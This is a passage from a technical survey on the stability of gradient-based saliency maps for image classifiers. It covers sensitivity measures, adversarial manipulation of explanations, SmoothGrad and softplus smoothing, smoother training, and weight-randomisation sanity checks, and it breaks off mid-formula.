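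A ReLU network's gradient is a sum over the paths from input to output that pass only through active units, and each path contributes the product of its weights. Balduzzi and colleagues assume that two typical inputs each activate half the units in every layer, and that a quarter of the units are active for both. Only half of the units active for one input are then active for the other, so every extra layer halves the share of paths the two inputs have in common. The correlation between their gradients after L layers is therefore 1/2^L, or about 0.001 for ten layers.

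ResNets have skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output, creating paths that no inactive unit can block. With these connections alone, the correlation falls more slowly, as (3/4)^L. Batch normalisation rescales each unit's values to a standard mean and spread. If the network also uses this and multiplies each layer's output by a factor β before adding the input, the correlation falls more slowly still, roughly in proportion to 1/(β√L). For 100 layers, the theory predicts a correlation of 0.7 with β = 0.1 and a correlation of 0.1 with β = 1.

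Balduzzi and colleagues studied why very deep networks are hard to train, not why maps are unstable. Their analysis applies only before training, and they expect shattering to decrease as training proceeds. The assumption about shared units also fits two ordinary inputs better than two nearly identical photographs, which probably activate most of the same units. The theory is therefore a reason to expect irregular gradients in deep networks, but we can't use it to estimate how unstable a trained classifier's maps are. Skip connections don't remove the problem, since the network in the bull mastiff example had them.

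### Measuring instability

Three related measures are in common use. Let Φ(x) be the map at input x. Max-sensitivity, which Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019) proposed in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, is the largest change in the map over all inputs y within a distance r of x:

max-sensitivity = max ‖Φ(y) − Φ(x)‖ over all y with ‖y − x‖ ≤ r

Average sensitivity replaces the maximum with a mean over inputs drawn from the same neighbourhood:

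average sensitivity = mean of ‖Φ(y) − Φ(x)‖ over random y with ‖y − x‖ ≤ r

The local Lipschitz estimate of Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola divides the change in the map by the change in the input:

L(x) = max ‖Φ(y) − Φ(x)‖ / ‖y − x‖ over all y with 0 < ‖y − x‖ ≤ r

Max-sensitivity can never exceed r times L(x). The two can behave very differently in a ReLU network, as the two-unit example shows. The gradient there jumps by (4, 4) at the border, a change of length 5.66. With a radius of 0.2, the measures at two inputs are:

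| Input | Distance to the border | Max-sensitivity | Lipschitz estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1.40, 1.40) | 0.141 | 5.66 | 40 |
| (1.49, 1.49) | 0.014 | 5.66 | 400 |

The Lipschitz estimate grows without limit as the input approaches the border, while max-sensitivity stays finite, which is one reason Yeh and colleagues prefer max-sensitivity. But max-sensitivity depends heavily on the radius. With r = 0.1, its value at (1.40, 1.40) would be zero.

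Published values are hard to compare for other reasons too. Researchers can't check every input near a photograph, so they sample or search, and the largest change they find may be smaller than the true maximum. All three measures double if the map's values double. Definitions also vary. Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, count only nearby examples from the dataset that have the same prediction, whereas Yeh and colleagues count every input within the radius.

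A map that is the same for every input gets zero, the best possible score, on all three measures, even though it explains nothing. Yeh and colleagues acknowledge this and therefore pair max-sensitivity with infidelity, which compares the output changes implied by a map with the model's actual output changes.

Explanation methods that don't use gradients can be unstable too. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola also tested LIME and SHAP, which estimate the importance of features by querying the model at altered inputs, and found both generally less stable than the gradient-based methods.

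### How far a small change can move a map

Ghorbani and colleagues tested the stability of the plain gradient, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT on 512 ImageNet photographs that a small network called SqueezeNet had classified correctly. Random noise disturbed the maps from all three methods. When every pixel value moved up or down at random by 8 (on a scale from 0 to 255), the 1,000 highest-ranked pixels before and after the change overlapped by less than 30% on average.

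That figure overstates how different the maps would look to a person. A bright spot that moves by one pixel counts as a complete miss, and Ghorbani and colleagues note that random noise did not substantially change the overall shape of the maps. Unrelated rankings would also overlap much less, sharing only about 2% of their top 1,000 pixels in a 224-by-224-pixel image, a common size for these networks.

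Changes chosen to disrupt the map altered it far more than random changes did, yet the predicted class stayed the same and the confidence barely moved. In one case, the network still correctly recognised a trailer truck in the altered picture, but the map highlighted a cloud above it. Of the three methods, integrated gradients was the hardest to disrupt. Maps for the smaller CIFAR-10 pictures were more resistant than those for the ImageNet photographs, which fits the argument about the number of features.

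Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, showed that small changes to a picture can make its map resemble the map of another, randomly chosen picture. They tested six attribution methods on VGG-16, a standard image classifier. For each method, they took 100 random pairs of ImageNet photographs and altered one picture in each pair so that its map would resemble the other's. The altered pictures looked almost the same as the originals, but their maps closely matched the targets. For instance, a picture of a dog had the map of a cat. No predicted class changed, and the median change in the whole list of outputs was about 0.001. The results were similar for the gradient maps of three other networks.

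Dombrowski and colleagues explain the result geometrically. Inputs with the same output value form a surface, and the gradient is perpendicular to it. If the surface bends sharply, a short step along it changes the gradient's direction without changing the output. In the two-unit network, the line of inputs with a score of 4.5 has a corner at (1.5, 1.5), and the two inputs in the earlier table lie on either side of that corner.

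They turned this idea into a bound for networks that use softplus, a smooth version of the ReLU:

softplus(z) = (1/β) × log(1 + e^(βz))

A large β makes softplus almost identical to the ReLU, and a small β rounds off the corner. Let n be the gradient divided by its length, and let p and q be two nearby inputs with the same output. If the gradient's length stays above some minimum in the neighbourhood, then

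‖n(p) − n(q)‖ ≤ |λ| × D(p, q) ≤ βC × D(p, q)

Here λ is the surface's largest curvature in the neighbourhood, D is the distance between the inputs along the surface, and C is a constant that depends on the weights. If the surface is folded, D can be much larger than the straight-line distance between the inputs, so the bound can be large even for very similar pictures. For a ReLU network, β is effectively infinite, so the bound sets no limit.

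The theorem shows that the map can change a lot over a short distance along the surface only if the curvature is sharp, which suggests making β smaller as a remedy. But the theorem is probably of little use for certifying a particular map, because C involves products of the sizes of the weight matrices and is likely to be enormous in a deep network. It also covers only the gradient, although the manipulation worked on the other methods too.

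### Input shifts that the model cancels out

A map can also change when the model's behaviour doesn't change at all. In *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) compared two networks that differ only in how they encode pictures. The second network receives each picture with the same list of numbers, m, added. Its first layer cancels the addition by replacing each unit's constant b with b − w·m, where w is the unit's list of weights. The two networks have the same weights, and they give the same outputs and gradients for corresponding pictures. Kindermans and colleagues therefore argue that a reliable method should produce the same map for both.

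Two tests of this used handwritten digits. In one, m lowered every pixel value by 1. In the other, m was a picture of checkered boxes.

| Method | Uniform shift | Checkered shift |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, Guided Backpropagation, PatternNet | same map | same map |
| Gradient times input | different | different |
| Integrated gradients, all-zero baseline | different | different |
| Integrated gradients, black baseline | same map | different |
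| Deep Taylor decomposition, all-zero reference | different | different |
| Deep Taylor decomposition, PatternAttribution reference | same map | same map |

Guided Backpropagation is a variant of the gradient that also blocks negative values at each ReLU on the way back. PatternNet highlights the input patterns that activate the network's units, and Deep Taylor decomposition is closely related to layer-wise relevance propagation. The experiment tested the checkered shift only on the methods in the last five rows, but the result for the first row follows from the identical weights. Kindermans and colleagues also tested SmoothGrad, which averages maps over noisy copies of the input, and found that it passes or fails along with the method it averages.

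As in the Celsius and kelvin example, gradient times input fails because it depends on where the input scale puts zero. Integrated gradients fail only when the baseline isn't shifted along with the pictures, just as the temperature baseline had to be converted too. This is a good reason to report the baseline, but a weak reason to distrust the method.

Kindermans and colleagues also say that the methods in the first row would fail for networks that have different weights but identical outputs for every input. This can happen with Guided Backpropagation and PatternNet, which depend on a network's internal structure, but not with the gradient, because functions that are equal everywhere have equal derivatives.

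### Whether an unstable map is a wrong map

Many researchers treat instability as a fault in the map. *Robust Explainability*, a 2021 tutorial on gradient methods by Nielsen, Dera and colleagues, calls it crucial that a small change to the input should not change the map much if the decision stays the same. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola argue that an explanation of a prediction should also hold for very similar inputs, partly because people may use it to predict what the model will do on those inputs. Ghorbani and colleagues imagine a doctor who uses a map to decide where to take a biopsy, and who would choose a different place if the map came from an indistinguishable image.

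Yet Ghorbani and colleagues conclude that the maps in their experiments were correct, and they attribute the fragility to the network. A sensitivity map measures the network's response to an infinitesimal change at one input, and the maps measured this accurately both before and after the researchers altered the picture.

*Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores* (Ju, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) makes this argument more generally. A stability test usually requires only that the predicted class stays the same, which is weak evidence that the model processed both inputs in the same way. With two classes, even a model that guessed at random would repeat its answer half the time. So when an attack on a text classifier replaces a few words and the attributions change, they may have changed because the model reached its answer differently.

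This objection seems to apply even to Dombrowski and colleagues, who kept all the outputs nearly constant, not just the predicted class. The sine example shows that the gradient can still take almost any value under that constraint. For gradient maps, I would therefore state Ju and colleagues' claim without the "may".

 The map is the derivative, so if the map has changed, the model's response to very small changes has changed too.

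The disagreement is about whether anyone needs to know how the output responds to such tiny changes. In the sine example, the derivative of 101 at x = 0 is correct for steps much smaller than 0.0001. For a step of 0.1, it predicts a rise of 10.1, but the output rises by only about 0.11. A slope of 1 would predict the effect of any noticeable change much better, even though it isn't the derivative at x = 0. An unstable map is therefore accurate for tiny changes to the input but can be badly misleading for larger ones.

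Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola suggest that how stable an explanation should be depends on its purpose. Someone debugging a model probably wants to see every influence on the output, including unstable ones. Someone who wants to understand both the model and the thing it models needs the influences that persist across similar inputs. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola think an explanation for this second purpose may have to be more stable than the model itself. However, if a classifier of medical scans responds strongly to faint noise, a map that leaves out the noise looks more sensible but hides a serious weakness.

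### Attempts to separate the map from the model

Several researchers have tried to design measures that separate a map's own instability from changes in the model's behaviour. *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations* (2022) proposes relative stability, which compares the change in the explanation with the change in the model's behaviour. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) lists three versions, which divide the relative change in the explanation by the change in the input, in the model's internal values or in its scores.

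Large changes in the gradient often come without large changes in the score, which undermines the reason for dividing by the change in scores. In the two-unit network, the two inputs on either side of the border have the same score, so the denominator is zero and a correct map is rated infinitely unstable unless the formula sets a minimum for the denominator. Using the change in the hidden units' values instead hardly helps, because those values only move from (1.5, 0) at the first input to (1.488, 0.009) at the second. A unit that has just switched on still has a value close to zero, even though its slope has already jumped from zero to one.

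Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robustness*, instead change which inputs count as similar. They object that older measures treat numerically or visually close inputs as similar even when the model responds to them differently. In one of their examples, random noise of at most 0.05 per pixel caused the model to misclassify about half of the resulting images. They count an input as similar only if it is close to the original and the predicted class's score is within a set distance, δ, of the original score. Their measure is the average change in the map over such inputs. They create these inputs with a separate image generator for each original picture.

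Kiourti and colleagues tested the measure on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and chest X-rays, with one well-trained and one poorly trained model for each dataset. The two CIFAR-10 models had accuracies of 83.9% and 56.9%. The new measure ranked the attribution methods in the same order for both models on every dataset. The ranking from an older sensitivity measure changed between models, placing integrated gradients last for the good CIFAR-10 model but fourth for the poor one. They conclude that their measure evaluates the attribution method independently of the model.

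The ranking is consistent, which is encouraging, but it may still be wrong. The measure still assumes that inputs with similar scores should have similar maps, which is false for gradients. The score condition is also loose. Kiourti and colleagues deliberately chose a high δ, and for their sample images they allow a difference of 5. If the other scores stay the same, a fall of 5 in the predicted class's score lowers a probability of 99.9% to about 87%. Their results also call for caution because SmoothGrad was the second most stable method but had the lowest fidelity, which means its attributions corresponded least well to the drop in output when they removed features.

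In *Meta-Evaluating Stability Measures*, Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2024) tested two stability measures, max-sensitivity and average sensitivity, on cases where they believed they knew the correct score. The first case used a decision tree, which makes a prediction by following a series of yes-or-no tests on single pixels, so the exact explanation is available. Both measures gave 0.000, as expected. In the second case, both the explanations and the predictions were random noise. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues expected a score of 1.0, but the measures gave 0.011 and 0.010, close to the perfect score of 0. They conclude that both measures are unreliable.

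The second result is hard to reconcile with the formulas. Two independent maps of standard Gaussian noise with d pixels are about √(2d) apart, which is greater than 1 for an image of any size. Values near 0.01 therefore probably come from how the experiment scaled or reused the random maps, not from the definition of the measures.

The first test also assumes an answer to the main dispute, because it requires a perfect explanation to be perfectly stable. But in a decision tree, if a pixel's value is just below the threshold at an early split, a tiny increase sends the image down another branch, where the tree checks different pixels. The correct explanation then changes abruptly, even if both branches lead to the same prediction.

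## Smoothing the map or training a smoother model

There are two ways to get a steadier map. One keeps the model and replaces its gradient with something that changes more slowly, usually the gradient's average over nearby inputs. The other trains a new model with a smoother gradient. Averaging is easier because it works on any differentiable model without retraining.

### SmoothGrad and VarGrad

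SmoothGrad makes N copies of the input, adds fresh random noise to every feature of each copy, computes the map for each noisy copy and averages the N maps:

SG(x) = (1/N) × Σᵢ ∇f(x + εᵢ)

Each feature's noise comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and a standard deviation σ that the user chooses. As N grows, the result approaches the exact mean of the gradient over the noise. The order of averaging and differentiating makes no difference, so this mean is itself a gradient:

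mean of ∇f(x + ε) = ∇f_σ(x), where f_σ(x) = mean of f(x + ε)

In *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution*, Wang, Ramkumar and colleagues (2020) describe SmoothGrad on a model as identical to the plain gradient map of a different model, f_σ, whose output is the average of the original model's outputs over noisy copies of the input.

In the two-unit network, the inputs (1.490, 1.480) and (1.499, 1.510) lie on opposite sides of a region border and have gradients of (6, −3) and (10, 1). With σ = 0.1, the second unit is on for 42% of the noisy copies of the first input and 53% of those of the second, so the averaged gradients are about (7.7, −1.3) and (8.1, −0.9). Averaging reduces the difference in each derivative from 4 to about 0.4, but it also makes the derivative for x₂ negative at the second input, where the true derivative is 1.

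The identity holds only for signed gradients. Maps usually display absolute values, and taking these after averaging still gives the absolute values of the gradient of f_σ, but taking them before averaging does not, because positive and negative derivatives can no longer cancel. At the first input, the average absolute derivative for x₂ is 2.2, while the absolute value of the average derivative is only 1.3.

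VarGrad uses the same noisy copies but takes the variance of the maps instead of the mean. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) cites an analysis showing that VarGrad is independent of the gradient and captures higher-order derivatives. For a smooth model and small noise, we can see why from the Hessian H. Noise ε changes the gradient by about Hε, so the variance of the i-th derivative is about

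σ² × Σⱼ Hᵢⱼ²

A weighted sum has no curvature, so VarGrad assigns zero to every feature, however large its weight. VarGrad therefore shows where sensitivity is uneven, not where it is high. The average of the squared gradients equals the square of the SmoothGrad value plus the VarGrad value, so squaring before averaging combines the two measures.

Noise can also push features outside their valid range. If a pixel is completely black, half of its noisy values are darker than black. *AdaptGrad* (2024) argues that these invalid values add their own noise to the map, and in a simple experiment estimates the proportion of this noise at up to 12.6%.

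### How many noisy copies are enough

The rippled function from the previous section, f(x) = x + e·sin(x/e²) with e = 0.01, has the derivative 1 + 100·cos(10,000x). With σ = 0.0005, the noise shifts the angle inside the cosine by about 5 radians, most of a full cycle, so its positive and negative values almost cancel. The exact average is

1 + 100 × e^(−12.5) × cos(10,000x)

where the e in e^(−12.5) is the base of natural logarithms, about 2.718. This is within 0.0004 of 1 at every x.

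The derivatives at the noisy copies have a standard deviation of about 71, so an average over 50 copies has a random error of about 71/√50 ≈ 10. Two runs on the same input could easily give 9 and −6. Reducing the error to 1 takes about 5,000 copies, and reducing it to 0.1 takes about 500,000. By contrast, as the number of copies grows, the average absolute derivative approaches 64 and VarGrad approaches 5,000.

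Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021), in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, proved a general version. The number of copies sufficient to bring the error below a chosen size grows with the square of the ratio of the largest gradient to that size, and only with the logarithm of the number of features. In their experiments, far fewer copies than this were enough, so the ripple is probably an unusually hard case. Still, running SmoothGrad twice with different random noise is an easy check, and a map that changes between runs needs more copies.

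### What smoothing does to stability and infidelity

Yeh and colleagues proved a bound on the max-sensitivity of any attribution map smoothed with a kernel, a function that sets how much weight each nearby input gets in the average. The smoothed map's max-sensitivity at x is at most the weighted average of the original map's max-sensitivity around x. With Gaussian noise, this holds because moving the input moves all the noisy copies by the same amount, so the change in the average map is the average of the changes at the copies.

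The limit is an average over the neighbourhood, so smoothing can make a map less stable at an input that was far enough from any border. In the two-unit network, with a radius of 0.1 and noise of σ = 0.1, max-sensitivity changes as follows:

| Input | Original gradient | Smoothed gradient |
|---|---|---|
| (1.49, 1.49) | 5.7 | 2.0 |
| (1.40, 1.40) | 0 | 1.5 |

The original jump at the border has become a slope that extends over a wider area, including the second input.

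Wang and colleagues limit how much the smoothed map can change between any two inputs. If the output's absolute value never exceeds F, the change is at most 2F/σ² times the distance between the inputs. This limit is too loose to be useful for images. For a probability, F is 1, so with σ = 0.1 the limit is 200 times the distance. If pixel values are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, changing every value in a 224 by 224 colour image by 1 on the original 0–255 scale is a distance of about 1.5, which gives a limit of about 300. But at this noise level the smoothed gradient of a probability can't be longer than about 8, so no two maps can differ by more than about 16.

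Agarwal and colleagues derive another limit from the largest gradient, G, stating that the smoothed map changes at a rate of at most G/(2σ). The constant appears to be too small, because for f(x) = |x|, where G is 1, the smoothed slope changes at a rate of 0.8/σ at zero. The dependence on σ is right, though, and this limit also doesn't grow with the number of features.

A stable map could still be a worse description of the model, so Yeh and colleagues also studied infidelity, the mean squared gap between the output change that a map predicts and the one that occurs. They proved that

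infidelity of the smoothed map at x ≤ C₂/(1 − 2√C₁) × average infidelity of the original maps around x

C₁ is small if the model responds to a perturbation in almost the same way at neighbouring inputs, while the neighbours' maps predict the response at x badly. C₂ is never more than 1, and it is small if the neighbours' errors have different signs and cancel. The theorem's stated condition is that C₁ is at most 1/√2 (about 0.71), but the denominator is positive only if C₁ is below 0.25, so the condition needs to be stricter. Smoothing is certain not to raise infidelity above the neighbourhood average only if C₂ is at most 1 − 2√C₁. If C₁ is 0.04, for example, C₂ must be at most 0.6.

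In the experiments, smoothing lowered infidelity on all three datasets, although the gain on ImageNet was tiny:

| Dataset and map | Max-sensitivity, before and after | Infidelity, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, gradient | 0.86, 0.23 | 4.12, 1.84 |
| CIFAR-10, gradient times (input minus baseline) | 1.15, 1.15 | 15.99, 13.94 |
| ImageNet, gradient times (input minus baseline) | 1.16, 0.59 | 0.25, 0.24 |

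These infidelity values come from large perturbations, such as removing whole squares of an image. Yeh and colleagues proved that the plain gradient is the best possible map for vanishingly small changes to single features. For the rippled function, the previous section showed that the smoothed slope of 1 works much better than the gradient for a step of 0.1. But if x rises from 0 to 0.00001, the output rises by about 0.00101. The gradient of 101 predicts this correctly, while the smoothed slope predicts a rise of only 0.00001.

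This may explain why published results on smoothing conflict. The review *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) cites evidence from 2020 that smoothing makes gradient-based attributions less faithful, while Yeh and colleagues found the opposite. Both findings can be right if the tests used perturbations of different sizes.

### Replacing the ReLU with softplus

Dombrowski and colleagues smooth the map without using random noise. They keep the trained weights but replace every ReLU with softplus when computing the map. The slope of softplus is

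1 / (1 + e^(−βz))

so a unit passes back a fraction of the gradient instead of all or nothing. They found that a β of around 1 works well. The method needs one forward and one backward pass, while SmoothGrad needs one of each for every noisy copy, typically 10 to 50.

For a single ReLU unit, the two methods are equivalent. The average slope of a ReLU over noisy inputs is the probability that the unit is on. If the noise follows a logistic distribution, which is close to a normal one, this probability exactly equals the softplus slope. For a unit whose weights have length 1, the matching noise has a standard deviation of about 1.7/β, so a smaller β corresponds to more noise. The proof doesn't extend to deeper networks, but Dombrowski and colleagues found that the two methods gave visually similar maps for those networks.

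They tested the method on pictures they had altered to produce a false map. Lowering β or increasing the noise in SmoothGrad restored the original map. An attacker who knows about the smoothing can target the smoothed map directly, but the maps from both methods were still much harder to manipulate than unsmoothed maps.

Replacing the ReLUs also changes the network's output. At (1, 1), the two-unit network has a score of 3 and a gradient of (6, −3). With softplus and β = 1, the score is 5.2 and the gradient is (5.5, −1.1). Anyone using this method should therefore check that the softplus copy makes roughly the same predictions as the original.

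### Smoothing along the path from a baseline

Integrated gradients already average the gradient along a line from a baseline to the input, but their maps can still be unstable. Myana, Jha and Wu (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, change how each point on the line contributes. At each step, they divide the change in output among the features using weights that add up to one:

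wᵢ = e^(gᵢ²/τ) / Σⱼ e^(gⱼ²/τ)

Here gᵢ is the derivative for feature i, and τ is a temperature that controls how evenly the weights are spread. With a gradient of (6, −3), the first feature gets 99.99% of the step's change in output when τ = 3 and 57% when τ = 100. Among all weights with the same weighted average of the squared derivatives, these are the most even. The attributions still add up to the total change in output, but a feature's own derivative no longer affects the sign of its share.

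Myana and colleagues tested the method on six ImageNet networks, using 200 steps from a black image and τ = 3. On three measures of fidelity, it led the best competing method by an average of only 0.44%. It also looks far more stable, with a max-sensitivity of 0.000086 on a ResNet-101, compared with 0.69 for integrated gradients and 0.14 for SmoothGrad.

Much of this difference could come from the scale of the maps, which affects max-sensitivity. Relative input stability corrects for this by dividing the change in the map by the map's length. On this measure, the new method's value for the ResNet-101 was 1.07, compared with 12.5 for the best competitor and 30.3 for integrated gradients. Across the six networks, the new method was between 1.4 and 13 times as stable as the best competitor, which is a clear improvement but far smaller than the factor of thousands found with max-sensitivity.

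As the temperature τ grows, the weights become equal and every pixel gets the same attribution, whatever the model does. In the experiments, fidelity and the ability to locate objects peaked at a τ of around 3, while the measured noise in the maps kept falling as τ rose. Choosing τ by stability alone would therefore favour maps that contain little information about the model.

SmoothGrad, with 50 copies and 10% noise, scored lowest of all the methods on two of the three fidelity measures for every network. The experiment didn't include the plain gradient, so it doesn't show whether smoothing caused the low scores.

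### Whether a smoothed map explains the wrong model

One objection to SmoothGrad is that the smoothed map, as the exact gradient of f_σ, explains f_σ and not the model used to make decisions. Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025) formalise this in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*. They treat f_σ as a surrogate for the original model and define the explanation gap as the squared distance between the two models' gradients, summed over the data. The plain gradient has a gap of zero by definition. They warn that a smoothed surrogate may be so far from the original that models with different behaviour get the same explanation.

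The best reply comes from a theorem of Agarwal and colleagues. Suppose we feed many noisy copies of the input to the original model and fit a weighted sum, plus a constant, to its outputs by least squares. The weights of this fit are exactly the SmoothGrad map, provided that the noise is Gaussian and the number of copies is unlimited. With one feature, the argument takes one line. If a is a noisy copy of x, then

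slope of the best line = cov(a, f(a)) / σ² = mean of f′(a)

The first equality is the standard formula for a least-squares slope, and the second is a property of normal distributions called Stein's lemma. The smoothed map is therefore both the exact gradient of another model and the best linear summary of the original model around x. The reply doesn't apply to averages of absolute gradients, which are neither.

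Even the best linear fit can describe a function poorly. With σ = 0.0005, the best line for the rippled function has a slope of almost exactly 1 but explains only 0.5% of the variation in the output across the noisy copies, and the ripple accounts for the rest. With σ = 0.1, the slope is the same and the line explains 99.5%. For f(x) = |x| at x = 0, the smoothed slope is zero at every noise level because the slopes on either side cancel, even though moving x in either direction changes the output.

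So the objection is right if someone presents a smoothed map as the model's sensitivity at x, but it is much weaker if they present the map as a linear summary over a stated range and report how well that summary fits. Sarpong and Commey argue more generally that attributions have meaning only relative to the assumptions behind them, including the distribution of any perturbations, and that studies should report those assumptions. For SmoothGrad, studies should therefore report at least σ.

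The forward passes on the noisy copies allow two useful checks with almost no extra computation. The average of their outputs estimates f_σ(x), so we can see whether the smoothed model predicts the same class as the original. We can also use these outputs to measure how much of their variation the linear summary explains. If either check fails, a smaller σ may help, but the map will probably be less stable.

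### Training a model with smoother gradients

If the smoother model is the one people use, its plain gradient explains the right model and no surrogate is needed. Training a smoother copy just to explain an existing model would raise the objection again, because the gradient would explain the copy instead of the model in use.

Mehrpanah and colleagues trained convolutional networks with softplus instead of ReLU. To measure how grainy a map is, they split it into spatial frequencies, with fine speckle at the high end, and computed the average frequency. They also used the difference between a method's average frequency and that of the plain gradient as a stand-in for the explanation gap, which is hard to compute directly. On Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, the results over 1,000 images were as follows (in the paper's units, with β = 0.9 for softplus):

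| Method | ReLU: frequency | ReLU: gap | Softplus: frequency | Softplus: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.390 | 0 | 0.202 | 0 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.286 | 0.104 | 0.196 | 0.005 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.396 | 0.007 | 0.205 | 0.003 |

Training with softplus made the plain gradient smoother than SmoothGrad made the ReLU network's map, and left SmoothGrad with little to do.

However, the frequency difference is a weak measure of faithfulness because it ignores where the bright areas are. A map with its bright spot moved from a dog to the sky would have a frequency difference of zero. Integrated gradients also have a very small difference here, although they measure contribution rather than sensitivity.

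The comparison also leaves out most of the accuracy lost with smoother activations. Mehrpanah and colleagues stopped training on Imagenette once a network reached 60% validation accuracy, so that the networks would be comparable. When they removed this cap, networks with smoother activations were less accurate. The effect of the activation function also may not carry over to other architectures. In a vision transformer trained on the same images, the plain gradient's average frequency was slightly higher with GELU, a smooth activation, than with ReLU (0.248 against 0.239), the reverse of what their theory predicts.

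Another option is to penalise curvature during training. Wang and colleagues penalise the largest eigenvalue of the loss's Hessian with respect to the input, which is the loss's greatest curvature in any direction. They report more robust maps without a significant drop in accuracy. For a ReLU network, their formula computes this Hessian from the gradients of the scores and the curvature of the softmax. The penalty therefore doesn't directly measure the jumps at region borders and must affect them indirectly.

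Adversarial training, a more drastic method, searches at each step for the small change to a training picture that raises the loss most, then trains the network on the altered picture. Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi combined this with feature-map smoothing in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, published in March 2026. After the network's first block of layers, they blurred each feature map (the grid of values that one filter produces), mixed the blurred maps using learned weights and added the result to the originals. They trained three networks on each of three datasets and compared the saliency maps on 1,000 test images that all three networks had classified correctly.

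| Measure and dataset | Ordinary training | Adversarial | Adversarial with smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, Fashion MNIST | 89.9% | 79.9% | 80.3% |
| Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | 90.9% | 80.5% | 80.8% |
| Accuracy, ImageNette | 96.3% | 70.8% | 66.6% |
| Output instability, Fashion MNIST | 11.03 | 13.12 | 11.77 |
| Output instability, CIFAR-10 | 2.33 | 2.55 | 2.54 |
| Output instability, ImageNette | 2.74 | 2.88 | 2.77 |

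Output instability here is the relative measure, the change in a gradient map divided by the change in the scores, and lower is better. Adversarial training made it worse on every dataset. Adding smoothing helped, but ordinary training still did best. This result is hard to interpret because the measure can penalise a correct map, as it did with the two-unit network. But when the researchers added random noise to the input and compared the maps directly, ordinary training gave the least stable maps and adversarial training with smoothing gave the most stable.

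The adversarial maps were also sparser, with more of their total in fewer pixels. On CIFAR-10, the Gini index, which is higher for sparser maps, rose from 0.49 to 0.68 with adversarial training and was 0.67 with smoothing.

Adversarial training lowered accuracy by about 10 percentage points on Fashion MNIST and CIFAR-10, and by 25.5 points on ImageNette. Adding smoothing increased the ImageNette drop to almost 30 points. That drop is surprisingly large given that the adversarial changes there were limited to 1/255 per pixel value, so the training set-up may be partly responsible. Besides improving the maps, adversarial training raised accuracy on adversarially altered CIFAR-10 pictures from 4.8% to 54.3%. If stable maps are the only goal, milder methods may be a better choice, since the gradient-length penalty that Srinivas and Fleuret tested lowered accuracy on CIFAR-100 by only 1.4 points.

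In a study of 65 graduate students with computer vision experience, 58% found the maps from adversarial training with smoothing the most comprehensible, compared with 15% for ordinary training. The students also rated how much each map made them trust the model's classification on a scale from 1 to 5, with an average of 3.14 for adversarial training with smoothing and 2.02 for ordinary training. The images came from Fashion MNIST and CIFAR-10, where the more trusted networks were about 10 percentage points less accurate.

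## Testing whether a map reflects the model

A map can look convincing without describing the network it came from. Nobody knows in advance which pixels a large network relies on, so researchers can't check a map against the right answer and use indirect tests instead.

### Randomising the weights

An edge detector marks sharp changes in brightness without using a network, yet its output looks much like some published saliency maps. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues pointed this out in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* and proposed a test that an edge detector would fail. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, and recomputed the map for the same image after each step. If a map hardly changes, it can't show much about what the network learned.

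They randomised one of their networks, an Inception v3 trained on ImageNet, in 17 steps. They compared maps using two measures of visual similarity and Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two maps put the pixels in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. On 50 ImageNet images, the gradient map's average similarity to random noise was within 0.002 of zero on every measure, so a clearly positive value indicates a real resemblance.

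The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed, because their maps changed substantially. Grad-CAM weights each feature map of the last convolutional layer by the class score's average gradient for that map, then adds them up. Guided Backpropagation failed on every network, as did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the Guided Backpropagation and Grad-CAM maps together. On a network that estimates children's ages from bone X-rays, Guided Backpropagation produced nearly the same map with trained weights as with completely random ones.

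In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels instead and trained networks until they fitted the shuffled labels on more than 95% of the training examples, which is possible only by memorising them. The gradient maps again differed substantially from those of normally trained networks, while Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of the digit in a handwritten 0.

Integrated gradients and gradient times input gave mixed results when the weights were randomized step by step. On Inception v3, the rank correlation with the original map fell to zero almost immediately for signed values, but the absolute values still resembled the original, and the outline of a bird remained visible after several steps. Both methods multiply a gradient by the input, and an image is still recognizable after being multiplied by random numbers.

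The choice between signed and absolute values can decide the outcome even for a plain gradient. In the two-unit network, the score is 3h₁ + 4h₂ and the gradient at (1, 1) is (6, −3). Suppose randomising the top layer changes the score to −2h₁ + h₂. Only the first unit is on at (1, 1), so the gradient becomes −2 × (2, −1) = (−4, 2). The signed values have swapped order, but the absolute maps, (6, 3) and (4, 2), look the same once each is scaled to its own brightest value. Both maps are correct, so their resemblance is not evidence against the method.

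Maps from a trained and an untrained network can also look alike because of the task. The digit is the only object in a standard MNIST picture, so both networks may respond mainly to it. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, designed tasks in which a trained network had to ignore part of the picture. In one task, each input combined two small photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one determined the label. Guided Backpropagation now passed the test, because its maps highlighted only the relevant photograph for the trained network but both photographs for a random one. The plain gradient did the same, so the test gave no reason to prefer it to Guided Backpropagation. The evidence is a set of example maps, but that is enough to show that the test's outcome depends on the task.

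Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found a problem with the plain gradient's good result. One of the visual measures, the structural similarity index, compares two maps patch by patch and includes the factor

(2σ_AB + C₂) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂)

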